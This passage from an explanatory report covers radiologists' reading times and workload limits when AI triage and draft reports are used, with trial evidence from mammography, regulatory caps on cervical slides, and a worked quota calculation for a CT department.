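The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 and the control group had 355, counting those found at screening and between screenings. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably cancers still undiagnosed in the control group when follow-up ended, including some that would never have caused harm.

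Such cancers raise the measured sensitivity in the AI group, but similar cancers that go undetected in the control group do not count as misses. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial is good evidence that a screening programme can drop most second readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but not that radiologists can spend less time on the readings that remain. Many Swedish regions have already started to use the method, according to Lund University. Those that cut reading hours by 44% may leave radiologists too little time for the remaining readings.

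### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they stop searching sooner and need more evidence before reporting one. In the test described earlier, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers hidden in their normal work but 12% when half the cases had cancer.

Triage creates two queues with very different cancer rates. In PRAIM, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 155 examinations overall, but in one in 64 of those not labelled normal and one in 7,700 of those labelled normal. Someone who read 5,000 examinations labelled normal in a year would find less than one cancer on average. Readers are likely to miss a larger share of cancers and raise fewer false alarms in that queue than if the examinations were unsorted, and to do the opposite in the other queue.

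MASAI's designers wanted this. Radiologists could see the risk score while reading, and Hernström and colleagues describe the expected change in their decisions as a "beneficial bias". The trial's overall results suggest that any such change did no great harm, but they don't show whether it occurred. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that her team is now running the software on the control group's examinations to compare readers' decisions at the same level of risk.

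The trade-off looks favourable for the programme as a whole on PRAIM's figures. If readers had missed all 20 cancers in the examinations labelled normal, total detection would have fallen by 1.2%, and finding 1.2% more cancers in the other queue would have offset the loss. A minimum reading time for the low-risk queue would probably not prevent such misses, since forcing people to slow down in laboratory experiments did not help them find rare targets.

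#### A queue in which half the women have cancer

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examines a much larger change in prevalence. Three Swedish breast radiologists shared the double reading of 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists weren't told the proportion. They read the set first without AI, then with AI six weeks later. The table compares their decisions with the original ones from routine screening.

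| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Half with cancer, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study readers found more cancers than the original readers and raised far more false alarms, as expected if high prevalence made them less strict. But a lower threshold can't be the whole explanation, because d′, a measure of how well readers tell cancer from normal tissue, also fell from about 2.4 to 1.3. At the original readers' d′, that many false alarms should have come with a sensitivity of about 98%.

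One likely reason is that the study's readers lacked the earlier images and patient histories that the original readers could use. The study therefore supports the direction of the prevalence effect but gives a poor estimate of its size. A queue like PRAIM's, with cancer in fewer than 2% of examinations, would also change readers' expectations much less.

Seeing the AI output moved readers back towards the original threshold, because the researchers had set the AI to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening. With AI, the readers missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. One reader changed 102 decisions from suspicious to normal after seeing the AI output, and four from normal to suspicious. A department that gives readers a high-risk queue and also shows them AI results may therefore lose some of the extra sensitivity that higher prevalence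 would bring.

### Reading the same case faster

Triage saves time by changing which cases people read and how many people read each one. Some vendors and researchers also report that AI output lets a reader finish the same case sooner, but the results vary widely, even for the same kind of image.

| Images | Reading time without AI | Reading time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, routine health screening | Median 14 seconds | Median 19 seconds |
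| Mammograms, half with cancer | Mean 21 seconds | Mean 13 seconds |
| Mammograms, an earlier study | 63 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Breast ultrasound | Median 6 seconds | Median 3 seconds |

Two studies of chest X-ray reading in everyday practice disagree. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, a hospital turned the automatic display of AI results on or off by the month and timed 11 radiologists over four months. With AI, the radiologists read normal films faster, but their times for abnormal films did not change significantly. They may have felt more confident calling a film normal when the software agreed, and spent time checking its marks when it disagreed.

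*Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* reported the rise from 14 to 19 seconds, which remained after adjustment for the radiologist and the type of finding. The study compared periods before and after the software arrived, so another change at the same time could have contributed. It also found the reverse pattern, with radiologists reading normal films more slowly and the rest slightly faster.

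The two mammography results in the table differ partly because the researchers timed different things. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues stopped timing when the reader decided whether to flag the examination, before the reader described any findings. Their readers were also seeing the mammograms for the second time when they used AI. The 38% reduction in reading time came with the drop in sensitivity described above, although specificity improved.

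*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) reports that the median reading time halved with AI, while accuracy did not change significantly. But one reader's median fell from 9 seconds to 3, most others saved only about a second, and two were no faster. A time budget based on the overall figure would be too tight for most readers.

Reviews tend to report more encouraging numbers. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI cut reading time by 27% and raised sensitivity by 12% in relative terms. Ciccone, Garofano and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, report that AI shortened reporting "by up to 56%", which is the best result among the studies they reviewed. They rated only 21% of the 23 studies in their review as having a low risk of bias in patient flow and timing.

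These studies don't support reducing the time allowed per case by a standard amount when AI is used. AI seems most likely to save time on cases that the reader can quickly agree are normal. If the department removes those cases from the queue, it also removes most of the opportunity for faster reading. A manager who subtracts the full savings from both faster reading and removed cases would count some of the same minutes twice.

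#### Drafted reports

Newer software writes a draft report for the radiologist to correct. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that, with one such model for CT, the average time to read a scan and prepare the report fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. Nvidia appears to have tested its own model, and the radiologists reported their own times.

The radiologists also said they had carefully reviewed each case first and had missed nothing. If they then used the AI on the same scans, the second reading would be faster even if the draft didn't help, because they already knew what was there. An earlier Nvidia test, in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), had this problem. Two radiologists read ten chest X-rays without AI, and each saw the same film again with AI output after only a short distraction. In a fair test, each reader would see half the cases with a draft first, and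 several weeks would pass before the second reading.

The time an AI draft saves also depends on how fast radiologists work without it. The New Jersey radiologists in the speed experiment described earlier took about ten minutes to read and report an abdominal CT without AI, less than the Nvidia readers took with it. The New Jersey scans may have been simpler, but a department that already works at that pace should not expect a draft to halve its time.

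A draft report mainly saves dictation time. The radiologist still has to search the images to check the draft's findings and look for any it omits. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong statement because nothing in the text points to it. To find out whether drafts save time safely, a department would need to test them on scans with known findings, some of which the drafts omit.

### Time pressure and reliance on AI advice

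If AI makes a department more efficient and managers respond by raising caseloads, readers will have less time to check the software's output. Two recent experiments tested how time pressure changes people's use of AI advice, although neither involved radiologists.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first worked alone and, two weeks later, saw the same images with an AI estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1:

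reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

If someone first estimates 20%, the AI gives 40% and the person's final answer is 30%, reliance is 0.5. Reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise.

The AI made up for much of the harm from hurrying. The countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it, so hurried people with AI were more accurate than unhurried people without it.

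The researchers also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer. They used a limit of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for some genetic tests. In 38 of 560 estimates (7%), people followed the AI from the right side of the limit to the wrong side, and these cases were split equally between hurried and unhurried conditions. Good advice corrected a mistake in only 29 estimates. The AI therefore improved the average estimate but did slightly more harm than good in deciding whether a sample reached the limit.

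When people accepted wrong advice, their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure makes such mistakes more serious. But each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The measure of reliance has a weakness too. In the example above, someone who changed their answer from 20% to 10% would score 0.25, despite moving away from the AI's 40%. People rarely give the same estimate two weeks apart, and haste probably makes their estimates less consistent. Part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may therefore reflect inconsistency rather than trust in the AI. Having a group repeat the task without AI would have shown how much of the rise was due to inconsistency.

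#### Matching faces in two seconds

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, avoided that problem by asking for both answers in the same trial. They showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether the two photos showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

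| | Two seconds | Five seconds | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people changed their answer | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Final accuracy with AI | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Relative fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong | 44% | 45% | 31% |

People changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for two seconds than for ten. Their first answers were less accurate after two seconds, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. The more frequent changes therefore don't necessarily mean they trusted the system more.

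The last row suggests that hurried people are also more likely to accept the system's errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each condition, too few to settle the question. The photographs had also disappeared before the advice appeared, so nobody could check the faces again. A radiologist can go back to the images if the time budget allows it.

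Rosbach and colleagues report that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment in which people searching medical X-rays with an automated aid looked at less of the image when they were under more time pressure. This is a particular worry for findings the software misses, because the reader may not look at the part of the image that contains them.

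Wrong AI advice can make radiologists less accurate even when no time limit is imposed. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists rated about 80% of examinations correctly when the AI suggestion was right, but 20% to 46% when it was wrong. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues note that less experienced radiologists are more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Reliance can also grow with use. In the American embolism study, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. An auditor couldn't tell which from the rejection rate alone and would need an independent review of some of the flags that radiologists accepted.

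PRAIM and MASAI both tried to make radiologists look at the images before they saw any AI marks. PRAIM's alert appeared only after a radiologist had called the examination normal. MASAI relied on an instruction to turn on the marks at the end of the case, which a hurried reader could ignore. A department that copies MASAI should leave enough time for that first look and, if the viewer allows it, record when readers turn on the marks. Readers who turn them on within a few seconds of opening a case are no longer following the method the trial tested.

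## Existing limits on reading speed and volume

US regulators limit how many cervical smears laboratory staff can search for abnormal cells each day, and have already decided how far to raise that limit when software sorts the smears first. Radiologists mostly have professional guidelines and payment rules instead, and few of the numbers in these come from research on missed findings.

### Hourly rates for CT and MRI

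In 2012, the Royal College of Radiologists recommended that a radiologist read up to six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or up to two complex ones. The Japanese College of Radiology recommended up to four an hour in 2022. Ivanovic and colleagues cite both guidelines in support of limits, but give no evidence that either reduced errors.

Hourly rates also allow high daily totals. In eight hours, a radiologist could read 48 ordinary scans under the British guideline and 32 under the Japanese one, well above the 19 to 26 per shift that Ivanovic and colleagues propose.

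The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022* (2022) replaced the British rates with departmental averages, and the next review is set for 2026. The table compares the time these averages imply with the time radiologists recorded during working hours.

| Scan | Reports per four-hour session | Minutes allowed per scan | Mean minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
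| CT, one body part | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| CT, two body parts | 10 | 24 | 17 |
| CT, three body parts | 8 | 30 | 17 |
| CT, four body parts | 6 | 40 | 18 |
| MRI, one body part | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| MRI, three body parts | 8 | 30 | 18 |

The recorded times come from 187 radiologists at seven NHS trusts over three years. Each runs from when the radiologist clicked to edit the report to when they verified it. The College added time for looking at the images before starting the report and for loading the next case. But its table adds no time for a CT of one body part and 13 minutes for a CT of three. A department that often scans the chest, abdomen and pelvis together should therefore check the 30 minutes against its own records before hiring on that basis.

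The College warns against using the averages as a minimum or maximum, to manage individuals, or in legal disputes. That is sensible, because the data record how long radiologists took but not what they missed.

Reading pace also varied with working conditions. Radiologists took an average of 15 minutes to read a CT of one body part during working hours and 10 minutes out of hours. When they read extra scans in their own time for a per-scan fee, they took 7 minutes. A four-hour session would produce 34 reports at that pace, compared with 16 at the working-hours pace. Fewer interruptions, easier scans or faster volunteers could explain the difference, so it isn't proof of careless reading. But a manager who adopted the seven-minute figure would more than double the expected output without knowing the effect on accuracy.

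### The time assumed in Medicare fees

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for each examination according to its relative value units. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that such units rely on agreed estimates of time, which can be subjective. Medicare doesn't require a radiologist to spend the estimated time on a scan and pays the same fee however long the reading takes, so a radiologist can earn more by reading faster.

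Muroff and Berlin put the output of American radiologists in private practice at 13,000 to 15,000 units a year. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis counts as 1.82 units. A radiologist who read only these scans would need to read about 35 a day to reach 14,000 units in 221 working days. Seven hours a day would allow 12 minutes per scan, or nine and a half if phone calls, meetings and breaks took up 90 minutes of that time.

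For 2026, Medicare introduced an "efficiency adjustment", a 2.5% cut to the work units and assumed time of most services that are not billed by time. Medicare based the percentage on a measure of economy-wide productivity, not on timings of radiologists or records of their errors. To earn the same number of units, the radiologist in the example would have to read nearly one more scan a day, leaving about 18 seconds less for each. A change that small would be almost impossible to detect in an error audit, but repeated cuts would add up.

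### The daily cap on cervical slides

The US cap on cervical slides followed a 1987 exposé of "Pap mills", laboratories that rushed staff through smears, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work. At that limit, the average is 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who spends four hours at the microscope may examine up to 50, and slides examined for a second employer count towards the same limit.

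The number came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues*, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presentation (Gutierrez, 2016). It is only a ceiling, and each laboratory's technical supervisor must set a limit for each person based on their performance and reassess it every six months (Gagnon, 2012, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*).

New York State lets a screener examine up to 80 gynaecological slides a day, which allows six minutes each over eight hours. A laboratory director can approve up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising the limit to 100 for all screeners and removing the exception, but contains no figures on missed abnormalities. Laboratories in the state already recheck a tenth of the slides that their non-physician screeners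 call negative. Pooling these results across laboratories and comparing them before and after the change would provide a rare test of how a daily limit affects missed abnormalities.

Some evidence suggests that screening time matters at about this pace. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* cites research in which cutting the time per slide from 5 minutes to 3.7 reduced the detection of abnormal findings from 10.4% to 8.3% and raised false negatives from 3.8% to 7.0%. Over eight hours, the slower pace gives 96 slides, which is close to the legal limit, and the faster pace gives 130, which is well beyond it. The result supports having a limit near 100 but cannot show that 100 is safer than 90.

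### How software changed the slide count

The FDA approved two semi-automated screening systems, one in 2003 and the other in 2008. Each picks out parts of the slide that may contain abnormal cells. If the screener sees nothing wrong in those parts and the sample is adequate, the slide is negative and nobody has to look at the rest. Otherwise, the screener examines the whole slide.

With these systems, the daily limit rose to 200 slides for one and 170 for the other. The manufacturers' studies had recorded each screener's hours and number of slides per day, but not the time spent on each slide. Laboratories then counted slides inconsistently, and in 2010 the FDA told them to use these weights:

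- A slide on which the screener views only the selected parts counts as half a slide, or 2.4 minutes.
- A slide that the screener examines in full from the start counts as one, or 4.8 minutes.
- A slide that needs a full examination after the selected parts counts as one and a half, or 7.2 minutes.

The total may not exceed 100 in an eight-hour day. If the software selects parts of every slide and a share r of the slides then needs a full examination, the largest number allowed is

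100 ÷ [0.5 × (1 − r) + 1.5 × r] = 100 ÷ (0.5 + r)

| Slides needing a full examination | Slides allowed in eight hours | Average time per slide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2.4 minutes |
| 10% | 166 | 2.9 minutes |
| 20% | 142 | 3.4 minutes |
| 30% | 125 | 3.8 minutes |
| 50% | 100 | 4.8 minutes |

This is a better model for AI triage than a flat cap, because the number of cases allowed falls when the software sends more difficult cases. A laboratory that planned for 200 slides a day would exceed the limit if even one needed a full examination.

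The weights still have to be right. At 10% or 20%, the formula allows less than the 3.7 minutes per slide at which detection fell in the research described above. The shorter time may be safe if the software reliably selects the abnormal cells, because the screener then has much less to search. The formula can't show whether the software does this.

Several specialists thought the limits were too high. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012) told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement for both manual and machine-assisted screening, but that changing the numbers alone would not be enough. Recommendations published in CAP Today would limit a laboratory's average to 70 slides a day per screener, using the FDA's weights. Under that limit, a screener who viewed only the selected parts of each slide would examine 140 slides a day instead of 200.

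A later study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention timed 102 screeners. The median time for slides examined only in full was close to the 4.8 minutes implied by the cap. Gutierrez noted that basing the count on the slowest quarter of times could require changing the cap. He proposed giving each screener personal weights that would start at the median and then follow that person's pace over the previous two to four weeks.

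Personal weights would suit people who naturally work at different speeds, but they could reward rushing. Suppose a screener cuts the time for a partly viewed slide from 2.4 minutes to 2. The weight falls from 0.50 to 0.42, and the daily limit rises from 200 slides to 240. If the manager then expects 240, the screener can't slow down again without falling behind. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range taken from the study, which would cap how far the daily limit could rise. Requiring an accuracy check before lowering anyone's weight would be a stronger safeguard.

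The same weighting could work in radiology, but half a case may be the wrong weight. In PRAIM, the German screening study described earlier, mammograms labelled normal took 58% as long to read, on average, as the others. PRAIM's radiologists could also still see the whole image, whereas cervical screeners see only part of the slide.

Newer systems show screeners a gallery of cell images chosen by AI. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, a 2026 study of one such system, lists staff shortages and rising screening volumes among the pressures on laboratories. In the system's US instructions, Hologic (2024) tells technical supervisors to set individual workload limits. US laboratories must follow the manufacturer's instructions for such devices, so a company that sells faster screening helps determine how fast screeners work, subject to the FDA's review.

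### Minimum times in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy has the best-developed standard for inspection time. Doctors inspect the bowel mainly while withdrawing the scope. Many services in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States therefore use withdrawal time as a measure of quality. Obaro and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who took less than six minutes had detection rates less than half those of slower colleagues. In England's bowel screening programme, detection kept improving as withdrawal times increased towards ten minutes. Doctors with longer withdrawal times also had fewer patients who developed cancer after a colonoscopy.

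These comparisons are between doctors, so some of the difference may come from skill or care. A randomised trial in China, led by Shengbing Zhao, tested the effect of time directly. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 37% of patients when they had to take nine minutes and in 27% when they had to take six.

A minimum time may achieve less outside a trial. At a Boston hospital, Mandeep Sawhney's team studied a policy of taking at least seven minutes. Compliance rose from about two thirds of examinations to nearly all, but doctors did not find more polyps. Many had already met the standard before the policy, which left less room for improvement than in the Chinese trial. Those who slowed down to comply may also have let the time pass without inspecting more of the bowel.

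Obaro and colleagues point out that a patient referred for colonoscopy gets a doctor's undivided attention for a minimum time, while a radiologist reading a CT scan of the colon may be repeatedly interrupted and have no minimum reading time. Their complaint is reasonable, but no randomised trial supports the 20-minute minimum they propose for the CT scan. A trial like the Chinese one could assign radiologists to different reading times and count the polyps that colonoscopy later confirmed.

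### Compulsory breaks

Some rules limit the time between breaks instead of the number of cases. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, these include a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. At 4.8 minutes per slide, a cervical screener would take a break after every two or three slides.

The rules grew out of laboratory research on the vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 papers on it in a medical database but only four studies of people doing their real jobs. Two were of radar operators, one of airport screeners and one of Norwegian mammography, so none tested the breaks that cervical screeners must take. The brief report of the wartime radar study described earlier doesn't give the number of operators. The later radar study mixed simulated aircraft into real traffic for 16 operators and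 found no decline.

The airport and breast screening results described earlier give little reason to force breaks on people who can already stop when they want. Those results don't justify abolishing breaks at a plant where a belt sets the pace, because inspectors there can't choose when to stop.

### The case for limits now

Frank Lexa, chief medical officer of the American College of Radiology's leadership institute, has called for national limits on radiologists' work. According to Health Imaging's *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits*, he proposed shifts of at most ten hours and an hourly limit that depends on the types of cases. Unlike a plain daily cap, the hourly limit would not treat a head CT and a complicated cancer scan as equal.

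Ivanovic and colleagues argue that other fields have made far more progress on safety than radiology has. Deaths in commercial aviation fell by 97% between 1973 and 2020, as did anaesthetic deaths in the United States between 1952 and 2005. Error rates in radiology have barely changed since researchers first measured them in 1949. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest that volume limits, combined with reading by subspecialists, might bring reductions close to those in aviation and anaesthesia.

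Their own data do not support a reduction that large from volume limits. Even the optimistic calculation above gives a reduction of 43% for a limit of 19 examinations. Aviation and anaesthesia also changed their equipment, training and procedures, so their records can't show how much workload limits achieved.

A survey of 42 heads of academic neuroradiology divisions, cited in the same paper, suggested an optimum of 25 to 33 examinations per shift. That overlaps with the proposed range of 19 to 26 only at 25 and 26. The survey supports the view that very long lists are undesirable, but it is based on opinion, as was the original cap on cervical cytology workload.

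Avoided malpractice settlements could cover the cost of a low cap. Ivanovic and colleagues cite a median settlement of $1.95 million in malpractice claims involving neuroradiology. By the earlier estimate, a low cap would require about 23 extra shifts for each recorded error it prevented. At a hypothetical $2,500 per shift, that would be $57,500 per error. Savings on settlements alone would cover this if about 3% of the prevented errors would otherwise have led to a $1.95 million payment. A hospital can use its own shift costs and claims history instead.

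### The case against fixed limits

Some radiologists and vision scientists oppose mandatory limits until research can support them. They accept that accuracy must fall at some speed or workload, but argue that nobody knows what that point is. A regulator could not set a useful minimum reading time from the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, because the time needed varied so widely between obvious and subtle cancers.

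Research on volume is too inconsistent to support a specific limit. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a study in which radiologists had more discrepancies in sessions with fewer than 24 reports. Those sessions may have contained harder cases, but the result shows that the number of reports can be a poor measure of workload.

Even where rules set no limits, radiologists are not free to choose their own pace, because managers set quotas and payers assume reading times. The evidence for those numbers is no better than the evidence for a cap. Anyone who rejects a cap of 26 because the evidence is uncertain should reject a quota of 60 for the same reason. A regulator could require a department to measure errors before raising caseloads without knowing the safest number.

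#### Different readers, different limits

Opponents also point out that readers differ and better training or software could make any fixed limit outdated. They want researchers to measure how each radiologist's accuracy changes with speed and set individual caseloads accordingly.

Cervical screening laboratories already set each screener's limit below a common maximum, but they have little data to base it on. If a screener examines 80 slides a day for 110 days and calls 90% of them negative, rechecking a tenth of the negatives covers about 790 slides. If one in 200 of those contains a missed abnormality, the recheck will find about four, compared with about eight for a colleague who misses twice as many.

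Chance can easily hide that difference. About one in five screeners with the lower rate would have six or more recorded misses, and about one in five with the higher rate would have five or fewer. A supervisor who raised or lowered personal limits based on six months of rechecks would often make the wrong change. Radiology departments record even fewer errors per reader, so for now they would have to use inserted test cases or several years of data to set individual limits.

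#### Scans that nobody reads

The most serious objection to minimum reading times is that, without more staff, slower reading means longer shifts or unread scans. If shift length is also limited, scans go unread. Obaro and colleagues, who favour minimum times, agree that leaving a scan unread is worse than reading it imperfectly.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census* reports that British demand for CT and MRI grew by 8% in 2024, while the workforce grew by 4.7%. If a cap had held the number of scans per radiologist at its 2023 level, about 3% of the year's scans, or 11 days' work, would have gone unread. A second year of the same growth would add another 22 days' work to the backlog.

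Under NHS England guidance, as described by the Society of Radiographers, no examination should wait more than four weeks for a report. A department under such a cap that started with no backlog and read scans in order would exceed that limit before the end of the second year. Some patients would then wait more than a month for a diagnosis, which could do more harm than the errors the cap prevented.

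This objection is weaker where AI triage reduces the amount of reading, because a department can use the time saved to keep its pace steady instead of adding cases, without delaying anyone's scan. In cervical screening, the rules let laboratories use all of the time saved to read more slides, because the weights halved the time for a partly viewed slide and doubled the number allowed.

#### The record of limits on residents' hours

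Opponents of mandatory limits also cite the rules on American residents' working hours. New York limited residents to 80 hours a week in 1989, and the national accreditation body set its own limits in 2003. Bertrand Bell, who led the commission behind New York's rule, later wrote that he had worked out the number informally on his porch. Residents slept more and were less tired, but a meta-analysis found no consistent benefit to patient safety.

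That is a fair warning against assuming that a sensible-sounding limit will reduce errors, but it is weaker evidence about caseloads, partly because an 80-hour week is still long. Also, when a resident on a ward goes home, a colleague who knows the patients less well takes over, and handover mistakes can cancel out the benefit of rest. A radiologist who stops after 26 scans usually leaves the next one unopened, so there is less to hand over.

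### How lawsuits affect the choice

A published limit on reading speed can be used in court even if it was meant only for planning. The American College of Radiology has no guideline on minimum reading speed, and the ACR Bulletin notes that its guidelines don't define the legal standard of care. But US trial courts have mostly allowed guidelines as relevant evidence. If a guideline suggested ten minutes for a scan, a lawyer could therefore show a jury that the radiologist spent only eight.

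Lawyers can already question a radiologist's reading speed without a guideline to cite. The ACR Bulletin describes a radiologist in South Carolina who had to answer questions under oath about workstation records showing how long he spent on an MRI scan and how many images he reviewed. Since no standard exists, each side can call an expert to say what was reasonable. According to the Bulletin, an allegation of reading too fast would probably not arise unless the radiologist had made an error, so jurors don't hear about the many fast readings that went well.

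Opponents of limits reply that fast reading is normal. They estimate that a full-time American radiologist who read only CT scans would have about 1.1 seconds per image, or 0.9 after allowing for interruptions. The radiologist in the Florida case averaged just under 0.6. But a speed can be normal without being safe, and seconds per image is a poor measure for the reasons given earlier.

The legal risk depends on the form of the limit. With a minimum time per case, a radiologist may breach the limit whenever they read an easy scan quickly. An average time used for staffing creates less risk, because half or more of all readings can properly fall below it. A daily cap doesn't set a time for any one reading, and if a radiologist exceeds it because the employer assigned too many cases, the record is also evidence of the employer's role.

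Workstations already record reading times, so fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to avoid measuring them. A department that knows each radiologist's usual range for each type of scan can at least show whether a disputed reading was unusually fast for that person. The same record could hurt the defence if the reading took half the usual time, or if managers had seen the radiologist speeding up for months and kept adding cases.

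## Working out and checking a time budget

An invented CT department shows how to turn a shift into a quota. Its radiologists work nine-hour day shifts, which leave 432 minutes for reading. Of every 100 scans, 60 are simple and take 6 minutes each, and 40 are complex and take 15. The average is

(60 × 6 + 40 × 15) ÷ 100 = 9.6 minutes

so each radiologist can read 45 scans per shift. The department then introduces AI triage that removes 40 of the 60 simple scans from human reading, and a manager has to set a new quota for the rest.

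### From a nine-hour shift to 432 minutes

The department first subtracts the time its radiologists spend away from the images.

| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Nine-hour shift | 540 |
| Breaks | −45 |
| 36 interruptions of 1.5 minutes each | −54 |
| Finding one's place again, 15 seconds each time | −9 |
| Left for reading | 432 |

The 1.5 minutes per call comes from phone records. Yu, Kansagra and Mongan (2014), in *The Radiologist's Workflow Environment*, counted an average of 72 calls in a 12-hour night shift, which took 108 minutes. Half of the calls lasted less than a minute, so a few long ones must have taken up much of the time. A budget should therefore use the mean call length, not the median.

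At that rate, a nine-hour shift would have 54 calls taking 81 minutes, leaving the invented department only about 400 minutes for reading. The call rate also varies through the night. Yu and colleagues found between 2.8 and 10.8 calls an hour, with more calls in the hours that had more CT scans. At 1.5 minutes each, calls would take 4 minutes of the quietest hour and 16 of the busiest, so an hourly quota that suits the quietest hour would be too high for the busiest.

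The 15 seconds for finding one's place after an interruption is a guess. In the experiment in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, interruptions significantly lengthened the task, and eye tracking suggested that readers had forgotten which areas they had already searched. A department could estimate this delay by comparing reading times for interrupted and uninterrupted scans of the same type, but the estimate would be too high because longer readings are more likely to be interrupted. According to research cited in *Simple changes to the reporting environment produce a large reduction* (Banziger, McNeil and colleagues, 2022), a call interrupts 37% of five-minute readings and 59% of ten-minute ones. So when triage removes short cases, a larger share of the remaining cases will be interrupted.

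Each department has to count its own interruptions because published figures vary so much. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* cites daytime studies that found interruptions every 4 minutes and every 12 minutes, which would mean 135 and 45 in nine hours. Residents at the University of Iowa had about 46 per night shift, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology residents face an average of 46 interruptions during 1 night shift*.

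Radiologists also have duties that don't arrive as interruptions, such as choosing how to perform a scan. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) puts performing and interpreting examinations at 66.7% of radiologists' time, or 360 minutes of a nine-hour shift, and personal time at 9.1%. These shares come mostly from academic hospitals, so Langlotz also tried 80%, which gives the invented department's 432 minutes. That figure suits a shift with few other duties. A two-hour meeting about cancer patients would reduce it to 312 minutes. The New York State Department of Health similarly prorates cervical screeners' daily slide limit by the hours they spend examining slides.

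Reducing interruptions can free some of this time. Banziger's team studied a hospital in Dundee that moved CT reading into quiet private rooms and sent other doctors' questions to a duty radiologist first. The median number of interruptions fell from six an hour to one, based on 20 hours of observation before the change and 20 after. If the invented department went from four an hour to one, each radiologist would gain about 47 minutes. The department would gain less overall, because the duty radiologist would still have to answer the questions. Fewer interruptions might also prevent errors. Banziger's team cites a study in which each extra phone call per hour above the average was associated with a 12% higher likelihood of a significant error in a resident's report.

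### The quota after triage

Of the original 100 scans, 20 simple and 40 complex ones now remain. Their average reading time is

(20 × 6 + 40 × 15) ÷ 60 = 12 minutes

and 432 ÷ 12 = 36, so the quota should fall from 45 to 36.

The department handles a third more patients per shift, even though each radiologist reads fewer scans and no one reads faster. For every 36 scans a radiologist reads, the software removes another 24, so each shift now deals with 60 incoming scans instead of 45.

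| Quota after triage | Reading time needed at the normal pace | Time available per scan |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 432 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 45 | 540 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| 60 | 720 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

Keeping the quota at 45 would fill the nine-hour shift, leaving no time for breaks or phone calls. A manager could correctly calculate that each shift can now handle 60 incoming scans, but then mistakenly assign 60 of the scans that remain after the software has handled the others.

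The averages understate the pressure on complex scans. If radiologists still need 6 minutes for each simple scan, a quota of 45 leaves 11.4 minutes for each complex one, and a quota of 60 leaves 7.8, about half the usual 15. A similar cut increased major misses in the New Jersey experiment.

It is also ambitious to assume that software will remove 40% of CT scans. Langlotz assumed that within five years AI could take over more than 50% of mammograms and 40% of X-rays, but only 3% of CT and other scans, and called the last figure speculative. If the software removed only three simple scans in every 100, the average would rise from 9.6 to 9.7 minutes and the quota would fall from 45 to 44. Langlotz expects software that only reorders the list to cut interpretation time by about 1%, so a department with that kind of triage has little reason to change its quota.

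### Counting by type of scan

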